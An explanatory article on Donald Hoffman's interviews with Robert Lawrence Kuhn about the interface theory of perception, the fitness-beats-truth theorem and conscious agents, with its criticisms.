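# Robert Lawrence Kuhn's interviews with Donald Hoffman on conscious agents, reality and conscious machines

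## The interviews and the question behind them

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the creator and host of the American public television series *Closer to Truth*, has interviewed the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman several times about perception, evolution and consciousness. Hoffman argues that evolution shaped the human senses to keep people alive, not to show them the world as it is. He compares space, time and physical objects to a computer desktop, which is useful but doesn't show how the machine works. He proposes that the underlying reality is a network of "conscious agents", units that have experiences and act on one another. In his theory, brains do not produce consciousness but are produced by it, along with everything else that people take for the physical world.

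"Consciousness" here means felt experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from intelligence and from merely reacting to things. A thermostat reacts to heat, but that doesn't show that it feels warm.

### Kuhn and Hoffman

Kuhn began as a neuroscientist. In the essay *A Landscape of Consciousness* (2024), which introduces his long paper of the same name, he says he took his doctorate at UCLA's Brain Research Institute in 1968. He studied the electrical responses that stimuli evoke in the pathway from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the cortex. He later worked as an investment banker and wrote widely on China. *Closer to Truth* first aired in 2000, and he relaunched it in 2008 with the producer and director Peter Getzels. About a third of it concerns mind and brain, and Kuhn says he has discussed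 consciousness with more than 200 scientists and philosophers on the programme's website and YouTube channel.

Hoffman is professor emeritus of cognitive sciences at the University of California, Irvine. His *Vita* (2018) lists a first degree in quantitative psychology from UCLA, five years as an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, and a doctorate in computational psychology from MIT in 1983, the year he joined Irvine. David Marr, one of his supervisors at MIT, did much to establish the view that vision computes a description of what is out there. Hoffman spent much of his career on the kind of problems Marr posed, such as how people recognise shapes and perceive motion and colour, and the US National Academy of Sciences gave him its Troland prize. When he tells Kuhn that vision does not describe what is out there, he is rejecting a central idea of the tradition he trained in.

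### The hard problem and two answers to it

When a tooth aches, a nerve in it fires, signals travel through the brain stem and thalamus to the cortex, and the sufferer winces and calls a dentist. Neuroscientists can trace much of this and may one day trace all of it. A complete account would explain the wincing and the phone call, but it would not obviously explain why the tooth hurts. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "the hard problem of consciousness" to the question of why and how felt experience accompanies brain activity at all. Kuhn likes to quote an older remark by Thomas Nagel about the relation of mind to body, "With consciousness it seems hopeless," and adds that he finds "hopeless" invigorating.

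Physicalism is the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. For a physicalist, the ache either is activity in the brain or is caused by it, even if nobody can yet say how. Idealism is the view that consciousness is the basic reality and the physical world derives from it. An idealist therefore has to explain how the nerve, the tooth and the dentist's chair arise from experience, rather than how the ache arises from the nerve.

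Hoffman chose the second route partly because the first has failed. In *Conscious Realism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Hoffman (2008) points out that researchers have found many correlations between brain activity and experience but still have no scientific theory of how brain activity could create, or be, experience. They normally take the correlations to mean that the brain creates consciousness. He starts from the opposite assumption, that the correlations exist because consciousness creates brain activity.

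Correlations alone do not establish whether brain activity causes experience or experience causes brain activity, so Hoffman's reversal is logically possible. But there is other evidence. When a dentist injects an anaesthetic and the pain stops, it looks very much like a physical cause affecting experience, and an idealist has to explain what the injection is if it is not a physical cause. The lack of a physicalist theory of consciousness so far is also a weak reason to think there will never be one. It is a much better reason to look at alternatives, and the interviews with Kuhn are mostly about Hoffman's.

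### The recorded conversations

*Closer to Truth* releases the same material as television episodes with many guests, short clips that each answer one question, and podcasts. The table lists the conversations between Kuhn and Hoffman for which at least a question or a subject is recorded. The details come from several places. Closer To Truth publishes the full transcript of the interview on evolutionary psychology. Mind Matters' *Brain Scientist* gives a partial transcript of the December 2022 clip, interspersed with the site's own objections. Stillness Speaks, a site about spiritual teaching, reproduces the programme's description of the clip on ultimate reality.

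| Conversation | Question or subject | Length | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview used in "Does Evolutionary Psychology Explain Mind? (Part I)" | Where did consciousness come from, and how does evolutionary psychology deal with it? | — | Undated |
| "What is Consciousness? (Part 1)" | The question in the title | — | 2013 |
| Clip on consciousness as ultimate reality | Is consciousness the deepest reality, from which everything else comes? | 8:19 | Undated |
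| "Is Consciousness Ultimate Reality?", episode with five other guests | If consciousness is the only true reality, how does it relate to the world? | 26:33 | Podcast reissue, 28 August 2024 |
| "Why did consciousness emerge?" | Did consciousness develop as the liver or the eye did, by mutation and selection? | 7:41 | 10 December 2022 |
| "Donald Hoffman on Reality, Consciousness, and Conscious Agents" | The nature of reality, Hoffman's theory of consciousness and its consequences | 56 minutes | 8 February 2023 |

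Hoffman also appears among the guests of "When Brains Go Bad?", a television episode about disordered brains.

The release dates don't reliably show when the two men spoke. The podcast that Closer To Truth released in August 2024 repeats the old television episode, which probably dates from about 2013. The clip from December 2022 may be just as old. Kuhn opens it by crediting Hoffman with the claim that evolution "drives truth to extinction", the point that the undated interview on evolutionary psychology had reached, and then asks how anyone can deal with reality if that is so. The clip and that interview could well be halves of one conversation. The order of posting therefore can't be used to trace a development in Hoffman's thinking.

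The time Hoffman gets also varies between interviews. Closer To Truth's *Is Consciousness Ultimate Reality?* has five other guests: Deepak Chopra, the writer on medicine and spirituality; the pathologist Neil Theise; the physicists Fred Alan Wolf and Frank Tipler; and Charles Tart, a psychologist known for his work on altered states and the paranormal. It runs under 27 minutes, which would give each of the six about four minutes, less whatever time Kuhn spends speaking. The eight-minute clip gives Hoffman roughly twice that.

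The longest conversation by far is the February 2023 podcast, *Donald Hoffman on Reality, Consciousness, and Conscious Agents*. According to Closer To Truth's notes, Hoffman discusses what is real, his theory of consciousness, and how the theory affects "everything from artificial intelligence to alien life and the Fermi Paradox". (The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe.) The notes don't include Hoffman's answers, so his papers and other interviews are better sources for his views on machines.

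### How Kuhn questions him

The interview on evolutionary psychology shows Kuhn's method best. He starts from the ordinary view that consciousness "obviously" came from an evolutionary process, and asks how this works. Hoffman first describes the textbook position, that ancestors who saw the world accurately left more offspring. Kuhn restates it, saying that a creature with accurate senses is "more likely to eat lunch than be lunch". Hoffman calls the standard view utterly false only after it has been explained in a form that a viewer would probably accept. Kuhn replies that this is a radical claim against something that sounds obviously correct, "so the burden is on you", and Hoffman agrees.

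Hoffman then reports computer simulations in which organisms that perceive the truth die out in competition with organisms whose perceptions track only fitness, meaning what helps them survive and reproduce. Kuhn responds that this result needs "a critical assumption", which is that what fitness requires of a species differs from how the world is really structured. Hoffman agrees that organisms that perceive the truth might survive if fitness and truth were essentially the same, but says that mathematically they almost never are.

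Hoffman had mentioned this condition a little earlier as an exception. Truth has a chance in the simulations when payoffs closely follow the structure of the world, as they would if more water were always better. Kuhn restates the exception as a premise on which the whole result rests, so the claim depends on whether payoffs for real animals follow the world's structure that closely. He immediately asks for examples from human life, and Hoffman offers water and salt, since too little or too much of either will kill. Kuhn also asks how many different fitness functions, the rules that turn a state of the world into a payoff, Hoffman tries for each artificial organism. Hoffman tries two or three kinds over millions of trials, a much narrower search than the number of trials alone might suggest.

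Kuhn then asks, "What does it mean for us?" Can people trust their perceptions for surviving, mating and eating, but not for understanding the world? Hoffman more or less agrees. He says perception is a great guide to staying alive but gives no insight into the ultimate nature of reality.

Hoffman did not, however, answer Kuhn's opening question about where consciousness came from. He replied with a theory about whether perceptions are accurate, and the conversation stayed on accuracy to the end. The two subjects are separable, since a physicalist could accept all of Hoffman's simulations and still hold that the brain generates the inaccurate experiences.

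The origin of consciousness does come up in the clip from December 2022, and Kuhn approaches it in the same way. After Hoffman compares perception to a desktop, Kuhn asks whether he intends a strong metaphor. If so, Kuhn says, the prospects look terrible, because nobody could work out a computer's source code and circuitry from the icons on its screen. Hoffman agrees that this would be very hard, so he chooses to "jump to the assumption" that consciousness lies behind the interface. He says this appeals to him because he and Kuhn are conscious themselves, so reality would not be utterly alien. He presents the step from "perception hides reality" to "reality is consciousness" as an assumption made to solve the mind-body problem, and does not claim to have derived it from evolution.

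Kuhn asks whether consciousness was there before evolution began. "That's right," Hoffman answers, admitting to "a tremor in my voice," since to be consistent he must place even the Big Bang within a framework in which consciousness comes first. He also grants that he has to work out what core of evolutionary theory he can keep without biologists' usual physicalist assumptions. According to Mind Matters, Kuhn then says that he had asked how consciousness emerged through evolution and that the answer is that it didn't, which Hoffman confirms.

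These questions get Hoffman to state his theory precisely, but they do less to test it. In the transcript on evolutionary psychology, Kuhn never brings in a critic of the simulations or a rival model with a different outcome. The interviews make the theory clearer but add little support for it.

### Hoffman's place in Kuhn's *Landscape*

Kuhn's restraint is deliberate, at least in print. His paper "A Landscape of Consciousness" appeared in the journal *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology* in August 2024 and runs to about 175,000 words. It aims to "collect and categorize, not assess and adjudicate", according to its opening, which is reprinted in Closer To Truth's *A Landscape of Consciousness* (2024). Kuhn wanted to include every contemporary theory that is distinct enough from the others and clears what he calls an arbitrary hurdle of rationality. An anonymous reviewer advised him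 to cut the purely philosophical and theological theories because the journal's readers would not much care about them. Kuhn replied that he cared about them and offered to take the paper elsewhere, but the journal published it in full.

In the paper, Kuhn sorts the theories into ten categories. Eight form a line from the most physical to the least: materialism, non-reductive physicalism, quantum theories, integrated information theory, panpsychisms, monisms, dualisms and idealisms. The other two, for anomalous and altered states and for "challenge" theories, come after the line. Kuhn calls the line a toy model and says a realistic map would need at least three dimensions. He then asks what the categories imply for four "big questions": meaning and purpose, AI consciousness (whether an artificial system could have felt experience), virtual immortality, and survival after death. He argues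 that we can make sense of such questions only in light of a particular theory of consciousness.

A website now extends the paper, and Closer To Truth says it covers about 500 theories in 11 categories. Materialism is by far the largest category, with 201 entries in the index of Closer To Truth's *Landscape of Consciousness*, compared with 44 for the idealisms.

Kuhn places Hoffman's theory among the idealisms, at the least physical end of his range, with Berkeley, Hegel and several Indian traditions. Hoffman calls his view conscious realism, the claim that the objective world consists of conscious agents. Kuhn's label still fits, since Hoffman makes consciousness basic and derives space, time and objects from it. The entry, Closer To Truth's *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, consists largely of Hoffman's own sentences, including his remark in the 2013 interview that he had been "forced" to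 take consciousness as fundamental because attempts to derive it from space and time had failed. Kuhn comes closest to commenting with the word "Remarkably", where Hoffman reverses the causation between brain and mind. This is typical of the paper, in which adherents describe their own theories and criticism is minimal. A theory's inclusion in the *Landscape* shows only that Kuhn found it distinct and rational enough to include.

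Kuhn gives his own view in 72 of the paper's 175,000 words. He included it reluctantly, because he thought complete silence might look like a hidden agenda. "Me, I just don't know," he writes, then offers a hunch, "something of a Dualism-Idealism mashup", which he can describe but dares not defend. Dualism holds that mind and matter are two different kinds of thing. His second choice might be some form of quantum consciousness, which surprised him because he had dismissed such theories entirely before writing the paper. His third is a kind of illusionism combined with theories from neurobiology. Illusionism holds that felt experience as people ordinarily conceive of it does not exist.

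So Kuhn leans partly towards Hoffman's view, and a viewer may want to remember this when Kuhn doesn't challenge a large claim. But his third choice is about as far from Hoffman's view as any in the *Landscape*. He also stated all three choices in 2024, after every dated conversation in the table except a reissue, so they are weak evidence of what he thought during the interviews.

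## Perception as a user interface

In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark use the name "True-Vision Argument" for the textbook view that perception became accurate because accuracy improved fitness. Marr accepted this view for people but not for flies. He thought a housefly computes a couple of quantities that let it catch a mate often enough, and has no real picture of its surroundings. Hoffman sees no reason why evolution should have had such a different result in humans.

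### The steak, the beetle and the icon

When Kuhn told Hoffman that the burden of proof was his, Hoffman began his argument with the example of a steak. In Closer To Truth's transcript, he says the steak is worth a lot to a hungry lion, much less to a lion that has eaten and wants to mate, and probably nothing to a cow in any state. The steak stays the same, but its fitness payoff, meaning its worth to a given organism in a given state, changes. Selection works on payoffs, so Hoffman expects it to tune perception to payoffs, and to the truth only where the two coincide.

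He also told Kuhn about the jewel beetle of the Australian outback, whose females are glossy, brown and bumpy. When people began throwing away beer bottles with a similar look, the males swarmed over the bottles and ignored the females. Hoffman says the species almost went extinct before the government passed laws to save it, but his paper with his co-authors describes only the mistaken mating, not a near-extinction. He concludes that evolution equips animals with "tricks and hacks" that last long enough for them to reproduce.

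The beetle example shows that a crude cue can serve a species for a very long time, but it doesn't show that the cue was unrelated to the truth. Before the bottles arrived, glossy, brown, bumpy things of that kind were generally female beetles, so a male that flew towards one was usually right. Hoffman's example also depends on his own ability to distinguish a bottle from a beetle.

In a clip transcribed by Mind Matters, Hoffman uses a computer desktop to explain to Kuhn how perceptions can be useful without being true. A blue, rectangular icon in the corner of the screen doesn't mean that the file is blue, rectangular or in the corner of the computer. The icon hides the diodes, voltages and software, and someone who had to deal with all of those would never finish editing a photograph. "It's not lying to you," Hoffman says. According to his interface theory of perception, perceptions likewise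 guide useful action without resembling what lies behind them. In this analogy, space and time are the desktop and physical objects are the icons.

Hoffman and Prakash (2014), in *Objects of consciousness*, extend the comparison to cause and effect. Dragging a file's icon onto the icon of an external drive seems to copy the file, but the icon's movement causes nothing inside the machine. Likewise, they think one billiard ball only seems to send another rolling. They also answer the objection that Hoffman should pick up a cobra by the tail if it is only an icon. They reply that he wouldn't, just as he wouldn't carelessly drag his work into the trash, because icons have to be taken seriously, though not literally.

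They concede that icons carry real information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality. So the theory does not treat perception as a dream or mere noise, and the dispute is over what perceptions carry information about.

### The simulated competitions

Hoffman's harder evidence comes from evolutionary games. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, describes one in which two simulated organisms look at several territories, each holding some quantity of a resource, and take turns choosing one. Quantities run up to 100, but each organism has only four percepts, which the researchers label as colours. An organism tuned to truth sees the smallest quantities as red and larger ones as yellow, green and then blue. If payoffs peak at a middling quantity, an organism tuned to payoffs sees the middle of the range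 as blue and both extremes as red. The computer treats payoffs as offspring, so a strategy with above-average payoffs makes up a larger share of the next generation.

Hoffman told Kuhn that in such games truth goes extinct "almost all the time". In their paper, Hoffman and colleagues say that strategies tuned to truth "often" go extinct when payoffs do not follow the structure of the world and organisms must use resources for memory and computation. Hoffman did not mention the second condition in the interview. It matters because an organism that uses resources for each piece of information has a reason to see less, however payoffs relate to the world.

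His group also used genetic algorithms, programs that breed, mutate and select candidate solutions, to test whether accurate perception would arise in the first place. They started from a simulated robot called Robby, which collects soda cans on a grid of 100 squares. Robby perceives only its own square and the four neighbouring ones, which gives at most 243 possible perceptions, and its genes determine its response to each.

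Justin Mark, one of Hoffman's graduate students, then let the robots' perceptions evolve too. A square could now hold up to ten cans, and the payoff rose from 0 for an empty square to 10 for five cans, then fell back to 0 for ten. The robots saw only red or green, and eleven extra genes fixed which colour went with each number of cans, allowing 2,048 colour schemes. After 500 generations, the successful foragers all used one colour for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other for 2 to 8. None used the colours to separate few cans from many. Hoffman seems to have had results like this in mind when he told Kuhn, "we can't even get truth to breed".

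However, with only two colours to represent eleven quantities, no robot could have seen the truth fully. The program tested which single distinction is most useful, and anyone who looks at the payoffs can guess the answer. Outsiders also have trouble checking the early work in detail. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce some of the first simulations but found no single code package that would let them do so exactly.

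### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Hoffman and their co-authors wanted a result that didn't depend on particular simulations. Their fitness-beats-truth theorem compares two organisms that have the same senses. Both know how probable each state of the world is, given what they sense, and how much fitness each state would give them. They differ only in how they use this knowledge.

For each sensory signal, the "Truth" organism finds the most probable state of the world given that signal and looks up that state's payoff. It then chooses the signal with the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" organism instead averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

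The paper's example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The first of two signals most likely indicates the food worth 4, and the second most likely indicates the food worth 3. An organism following the Truth strategy therefore chooses the first signal, which yields 5 on average. The second signal has a one-in-five chance of indicating the food worth 20, which raises its average to 6.6, so an organism following the Fitness-only strategy chooses it.

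According to the theorem, across all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of percepts. This minimum is one half with five percepts and about 98% with 100.

The Truth strategy loses because it discards everything except its best guess. If it kept the full list of probabilities and weighted the payoffs by them, it would make exactly the same choices as Fitness-only. So the theorem shows that a strategy does worse by treating a guess as a certainty, which is a much weaker result than the theorem's name suggests. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes the underlying problem as "fitness needs truth", meaning that the winning organism must know the real probabilities of things in the world, or act as if it did.

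Prakash and colleagues chose this set-up to compare both strategies on equal terms, and they don't believe that real perception consists of inferences about an objective world. In the abstract of the journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), they therefore make the result conditional, writing that Fitness-only would still do better if perception did involve such inferences. This is a fair argument against vision scientists who think that organisms act on their single most probable interpretation, but it is much weaker against those who think that organisms also take their uncertainty into account.

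A critic could also call the theorem circular. In the model, selection is based on payoffs, and Fitness-only is by definition the strategy with the highest expected payoff, so Truth can't beat it. But the definition doesn't determine how often the two strategies choose differently.

To estimate that, the proof in the preprint makes the very abstract assumption that all pairings of the two organisms' favourite choices are equally likely. This would make sense if payoffs were scattered at random over the states of the world, but real payoffs are usually smoother. Two nearly equal amounts of water are worth nearly the same to a thirsty animal, so the payoff of the most probable amount is often a decent guide to the average payoff. Prakash and colleagues answer a different objection, that payoffs change over time, by pointing out that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment,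 but this doesn't address smoothness. In *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience*, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman (2022) cites an older theorem that any good regulator of a system must contain a model of the parts it regulates, which seems to support the opposite conclusion.

### A worked example with water

An invented example shows what must be true of the world for the argument to hold. A patch can hold any whole number of units of water from 1 to 9, and the payoffs for drinking from it are 1, 3, 6, 8, 9, 8, 6, 3 and 1, respectively. An organism finds two patches, each equally likely to hold any of the nine amounts, and picks one.

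Suppose it has two percepts, "little" for 1 to 4 and "much" for 5 to 9, and prefers "much". The average payoff is 5.4 for patches that look like "much" and 4.5 for patches that look like "little", so its percepts hardly help, and it averages 5.22. A rival sees "good" for 3 to 7 and "bad" for everything else. Its good patches have an average payoff of 7.4 and its bad ones only 2, so it averages 6.33. The rival can't tell very small amounts from very large ones, but it will have more descendants.

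If the payoffs instead simply rise with the amount, the organism tuned to payoffs also does best by seeing "little" and "much", and the gap disappears. Hoffman's argument therefore assumes, as Kuhn drew out of him, that what fitness requires differs from how the world is structured. Hoffman regards water and salt as typical because the body has to keep so many things within limits.

The table adds an organism that can tell all nine amounts apart, and a second task, such as finding a pool to hide in, where the payoff equals the amount of water.

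| What the organism can tell apart | Average payoff, drinking | Average payoff, hiding |
|---|---|---|
| "Little" (1–4) from "much" (5–9) | 5.22 | 6.11 |
| "Good" (3–7) from "bad" (the rest) | 6.33 | 5.00 |
| All nine amounts | 6.63 | 6.48 |

The organism with the most accurate perception does best at both tasks, because it knows how much water there is and can work out what that amount is worth for each. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues state the general rule that if a representation keeps every existing distinction and adds new ones, its best attainable payoff can't fall, as long as the extra detail carries no penalty. Accurate perception lost in Hoffman's games because the organisms had few percepts or were penalized for having more.

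Leslie Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism: A Critical Review*, goes further and accuses Hoffman's group of rigging the game by using four ordered colours, which put a boundary at the peak of the payoffs. Three or five colours would have given the best quantities their own colour. The water example partly supports Allan. With three equal bands (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9), the truth-tuned organism rises to 6.11, which narrows the gap, but three percepts tuned to payoffs can still reach 6.51.

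Hoffman and Prakash rightly point out that an animal needs calories and time to gather information, and that the slower gazelle is the one that gets eaten. Nobody should therefore expect evolution to produce an animal that perceives everything. But how much detail is worth perceiving depends on how many calories and how much time it takes, and on what it can do for the animal. A general theorem can't determine that.

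The interface's advantage also depends on how many tasks an animal has. In the table, "good" and "bad" are useless for hiding, since both kinds of patch hold the same amount of water on average. If drinking and hiding matter equally, the organism tuned to drinking and the one that sees "little" and "much" both average 5.67, so the interface has no advantage.

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations in which selection depended only on fitness. As they added independent goals, the fittest perceptual systems became more accurate, until there was no difference between an interface and truthful perception. To illustrate, they imagine a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water but whose food lives in fresh water. If the frog sees water only as good or bad for its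 eggs, it can't find food.

The result assumes that perception doesn't change with the goal. Hoffman's group has suggested that evolution could avoid the problem by building separate representations for different groups of tasks. Berke and colleagues reply, in effect, that this doesn't match ordinary experience, since a stick doesn't look dramatically different when you want to fight with it instead of burn it. They also quote Hoffman and Manish Singh from 2012, who saw "no principled reason why" more goals should produce truthful perception but left the question open for modelling. Berke and colleagues have now done some of that modelling, and the results went against the interface theory.

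A changing environment may have a similar effect. Angelucci et al. argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that information that looks useless now can, up to a point, raise an organism's fitness later, even compared with an organism that lacks this information but uses the same number of bits.

These findings fit human perception better than Mark's robots do. An empty square and a square with ten cans looked the same to the robots. A dry well and a flood are both bad for a thirsty person, but nobody confuses them, presumably because people need to search for water when a well is dry and run away from a flood.

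### Does the argument defeat itself?

All the evidence for evolution came through people's senses. Biologists looked at beetles and fossils, and Hoffman read the results of his simulations on a screen. If perception doesn't show the world as it is, he seems to have undermined the evidence for the theory he started from.

Allan describes the problem with three statements: perception supports the claim that perception evolved by natural selection; perception did evolve that way; and natural selection generally drives true perceptions to extinction. Hoffman accepts all three, but Allan thinks they are inconsistent. In *Debunking interface theory*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Bagwell (2023) argues at length that the theory is self-defeating. The hosts of the podcast Mind Chat spent much of their episode *Donald Hoffman: What is Reality?* on that paper.

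Hoffman has replied in several ways. In 2014, he and Prakash appealed to "universal Darwinism", the idea that evolution is at its core an abstract procedure of variation, selection and retention. This procedure could operate on anything, so a theorist can use it without assuming that DNA and bodies exist when nobody perceives them. They also argued that there was no contradiction because they were offering a hypothesis with testable predictions. Allan answers that making predictions doesn't remove an inconsistency, and that the tests would again rely on perception.

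In 2015 Hoffman and his co-authors added that their argument applies only to perception. They said selection might well favour sound arithmetic and logic, since an animal that miscounts its payoffs will suffer. Allan accepts that selection may favour sound arithmetic, but says it doesn't help if the apples one is adding up are really oranges. Hoffman later compared theories to ladders that one may kick away after climbing them. Allan objects that this ladder included organisms, food and DNA, and that evolution without them is "a process without a subject".

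Allan's three statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a perception can support a belief without resembling what the belief is about. The needle on a gauge, for example, supports a belief about pressure, but only because it moves as the pressure changes. Hoffman needs a similar correspondence between the fossils and gene sequences that people see and whatever process really produced them.

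The ladder reply works against vision scientists who argue from evolution that perception is accurate. Hoffman can borrow their premise, without believing in DNA himself, and show that their conclusion doesn't follow. But he also claims that selection really did shape our perceptions into an interface, and that claim requires evolution to be true, at least in its abstract form.

Bagwell holds that the appeal to universal Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma. One possible version concerns fossils and gene sequences. If they reflect a real process of variation and selection behind the interface, then perception, with some help from instruments, has revealed part of the structure of reality. If they don't, Hoffman has no reason to believe that selection shaped perception at all.

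The premise that Kuhn identified has the same problem. Hoffman supports it with the examples of water and salt, but Hoffman and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat such things as objective only for the sake of example, and that on the interface theory these things are just symbols. In that case, the facts about thirst and drowning show how payoffs relate to one set of icons. On this theory, nobody has been able to check whether payoffs follow the structure of the reality behind the icons.

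Hoffman could retreat to the milder claim that perception is selective, simplified and biased towards what matters for survival. Allan finds a hint of this in a 2019 interview, where Hoffman said that evolution had shaped the interface "mostly" to report what keeps us alive. The simulations support this claim well, and few vision scientists would dispute it. But if it is true, space and objects could still be real, and we could simply perceive them imperfectly.

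Even the full interface theory would not show that reality is mental, so conscious realism needs a separate argument. As Allan points out, if all perceptions were untrue, this would show only that we can't accurately sense the properties of mind-independent objects, if there are any. The theorem describes the world as a set of states with probabilities and payoffs, which could be states of matter, of minds or of something else. The desktop analogy doesn't imply a mental reality either, since the icons on an actual desktop hide physical circuitry.

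## Conscious agents as the basis of reality

In the clip "Why did consciousness emerge?", Hoffman assumes that consciousness lies behind the interface and existed before evolution began. In the transcript on Mind Matters, he says that on the standard view, the Big Bang happened 13.7 billion years ago and consciousness arose much later, by accident, on Earth and maybe elsewhere. He wants to rewrite that whole history so that it starts from consciousness but still agrees with current science.

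Hoffman also argues to Kuhn that consciousness did not emerge through evolution, since nobody has been able to say what it evolved for. "It's the ground from which evolution occurs," he says. Explaining what consciousness evolved for is a real difficulty for people who think experience has no effects of its own. But a physicalist who thinks pain is a kind of brain activity can say it evolved for what that activity does, such as making an animal protect an injured foot. Traits can also evolve as by-products without being useful. For example, blood is red because of the chemistry that carries oxygen, and its color need not have any benefit.

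Hoffman has no finished replacement for the standard history, only sketches of two almost opposite ideas. In 2014, Hoffman and Prakash suggested that conscious agents compete for information, and said that ordinary evolutionary theory must reappear when their deeper theory is translated into human terms of space and time. In *Fusions of Consciousness*, Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023) ask whether competition is an artefact of that translation, with no scarcity at all among the agents.

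### What a conscious agent is

Hoffman and Prakash took Alan Turing as their model. Turing gave a simple definition of an abstract machine and conjectured that it could compute anything computable. They define a conscious agent and conjecture that agents, alone or in networks, can represent every property of consciousness. An agent has six parts:

- a set of possible experiences, *X*
- a set of possible actions, *G*
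- a perception kernel, *P*, which gives the probability of each experience for each state of the world
- a decision kernel, *D*, which gives the probability of each action for each experience
- an action kernel, *A*, which gives the probability of each new state of the world for each action
- a counter, *N*, which goes up by one at each step

The definition includes a world but doesn't describe it. Conscious realism is the claim that this world consists entirely of conscious agents. If there are only two, the action kernel of each is the perception kernel of the other, because each agent acts on the world by changing what the other experiences.

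Suppose the first agent experiences red. Its decision kernel makes it act "left" with probability 0.8 and "right" with probability 0.2. The second agent sees left as red with probability 0.9 and right as red with probability 0.1. The probability that the second agent sees red is therefore

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the first agent acts left with probability only 0.3 after seeing green, the second agent then sees red with probability 0.34. If the second agent responds by the same rules and the first agent starts with red, the first agent sees red again after one round trip with probability 0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.34, or about 0.64. After many round trips, the chance of red settles at about 0.57, whichever colour came first.

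"Left" and "right" are only labels here, since agents have no size or location. The definition also includes no goals or self. Hoffman says in Edge's *Realism Is False* that he will try to build a self, memory and intelligence out of networks of agents. However, he and Prakash include free will from the start, treating the probabilities in the decision kernel as choices that nothing further determines.

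Hoffman and Prakash now lead the Trace Institute, a research initiative that, according to its *What is the true nature of reality?*, plans to launch in 2027. The institute's draft *Whitepaper* gives a simpler definition, in which an agent has only experiences, a counter and one kernel. The kernel goes directly from each experience to the next, like the round trip above. The draft leaves open whether that kernel can always be divided into a part inside the agent and a part outside it.

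### Conscious realism and its rivals

George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist, held that for an object to exist is for someone to perceive it, and that God's perception keeps a tree in existence when nobody else is looking. Hoffman holds that there is no tree when nobody looks, but that the agents that prompted people to see one still exist. He and Prakash therefore reject solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists.

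Panpsychists usually hold that electrons are real and have some very simple experience. Hoffman thinks electrons and rocks are icons, so they can't have experiences. But he thinks that anyone who looks at a rock is interacting with conscious agents, about which the interface reveals almost nothing. His view is closer to that of Leibniz, who thought the world consisted of simple substances containing only perceptions and changes of perception. Unlike those substances, Hoffman's agents act on one another.

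Hoffman's view differs from the simulation hypothesis, on which our world runs on somebody's computer, though his talk of headsets and video games can make the two sound alike. His conscious agents don't run on anything, whereas a simulation needs hardware in some further world. People who believe we live in a simulation can also be thorough physicalists.

Like any idealist, Hoffman has to explain why an anaesthetic stops pain if it isn't a physical cause. Hoffman and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a magnetic device suppresses an area called V4 on the left side of the brain. The right half of the person's visual field loses its colour until the device is removed. They compare this to virtual tennis, in which a racket seems to drive the ball but a hidden computer produces all the motion. The comparison shows that changing what we do with a visible object can reliably change what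 we experience, even if the object isn't the cause. But nobody can yet say which interactions between agents look to us like a magnet beside a brain, while an engineer could identify the voltages that move the virtual ball.

Philip Goff, a philosopher who defends panpsychism, raises a different problem. Our ability to judge what others feel from their faces and behaviour also evolved, so if evolution gives us a reason to distrust our senses, it also gives us a reason to distrust our belief that other people are conscious. Hoffman and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory doesn't cover what lies behind the interface, and that conscious agents are a separate proposal. They add that it would probably harm our survival to believe that others were zombies, beings that act like people but feel nothing. This point doesn't help them, since they argue that usefulness for survival is no sign of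 truth.

### Combining and fusing agents

If everything consists of agents, Hoffman has to explain how multiple agents can combine into one person. William James illustrated this problem in 1890 with the example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. However hard they think and however closely they stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

Hoffman and Prakash prove that two agents acting on each other also satisfy the definition of a single agent. In their proof, each experience of the combined agent is a pair, with one experience from each of the two original agents. They say that if one agent sees only brightness and the other only hue, the combined agent can see hues of varying brightness. James could answer that writing "bright" and "blue" as a pair doesn't mean that a subject sees bright blue.

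A reader of an early draft complained that the combined agent's decisions were just two separate decisions. Hoffman and Prakash replied that the decisions become less and less independent, until the agents are "fully entangled". However, their equations for two agents don't produce this result. At each step, an agent's action depends only on its own last experience, and its experience depends only on the other agent's last action. The four messages passing around this loop therefore never combine, and they stay independent if they start out that way.

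In larger networks, an agent can combine messages from two others and base its decision on both. This would integrate information, but it wouldn't show that there is one subject. A company's departments also integrate information, but few people think the company has experiences of its own.

In 2023 Hoffman and colleagues added a second process, which they call fusion. A fused agent has a single new experience instead of keeping its members' experiences as a combined agent does. They start with one agent that sees only red and another that sees only green. The combined agent goes from red to green with probability *x* and from green to red with probability *y*, and they take it as an axiom that any values are possible. These probabilities form a rule that, when applied repeatedly, usually approaches one for which *x* + *y* = 1, so that the next colour no longer depends on the present one.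 They say that such a rule marks the fusion of the two agents and the creation of a new experience. In a grant proposal from the same year, *Conscious Agents and the Subatomic World*, Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay (2023) suggest yellow as the new experience when the mixture of red and green is roughly even.

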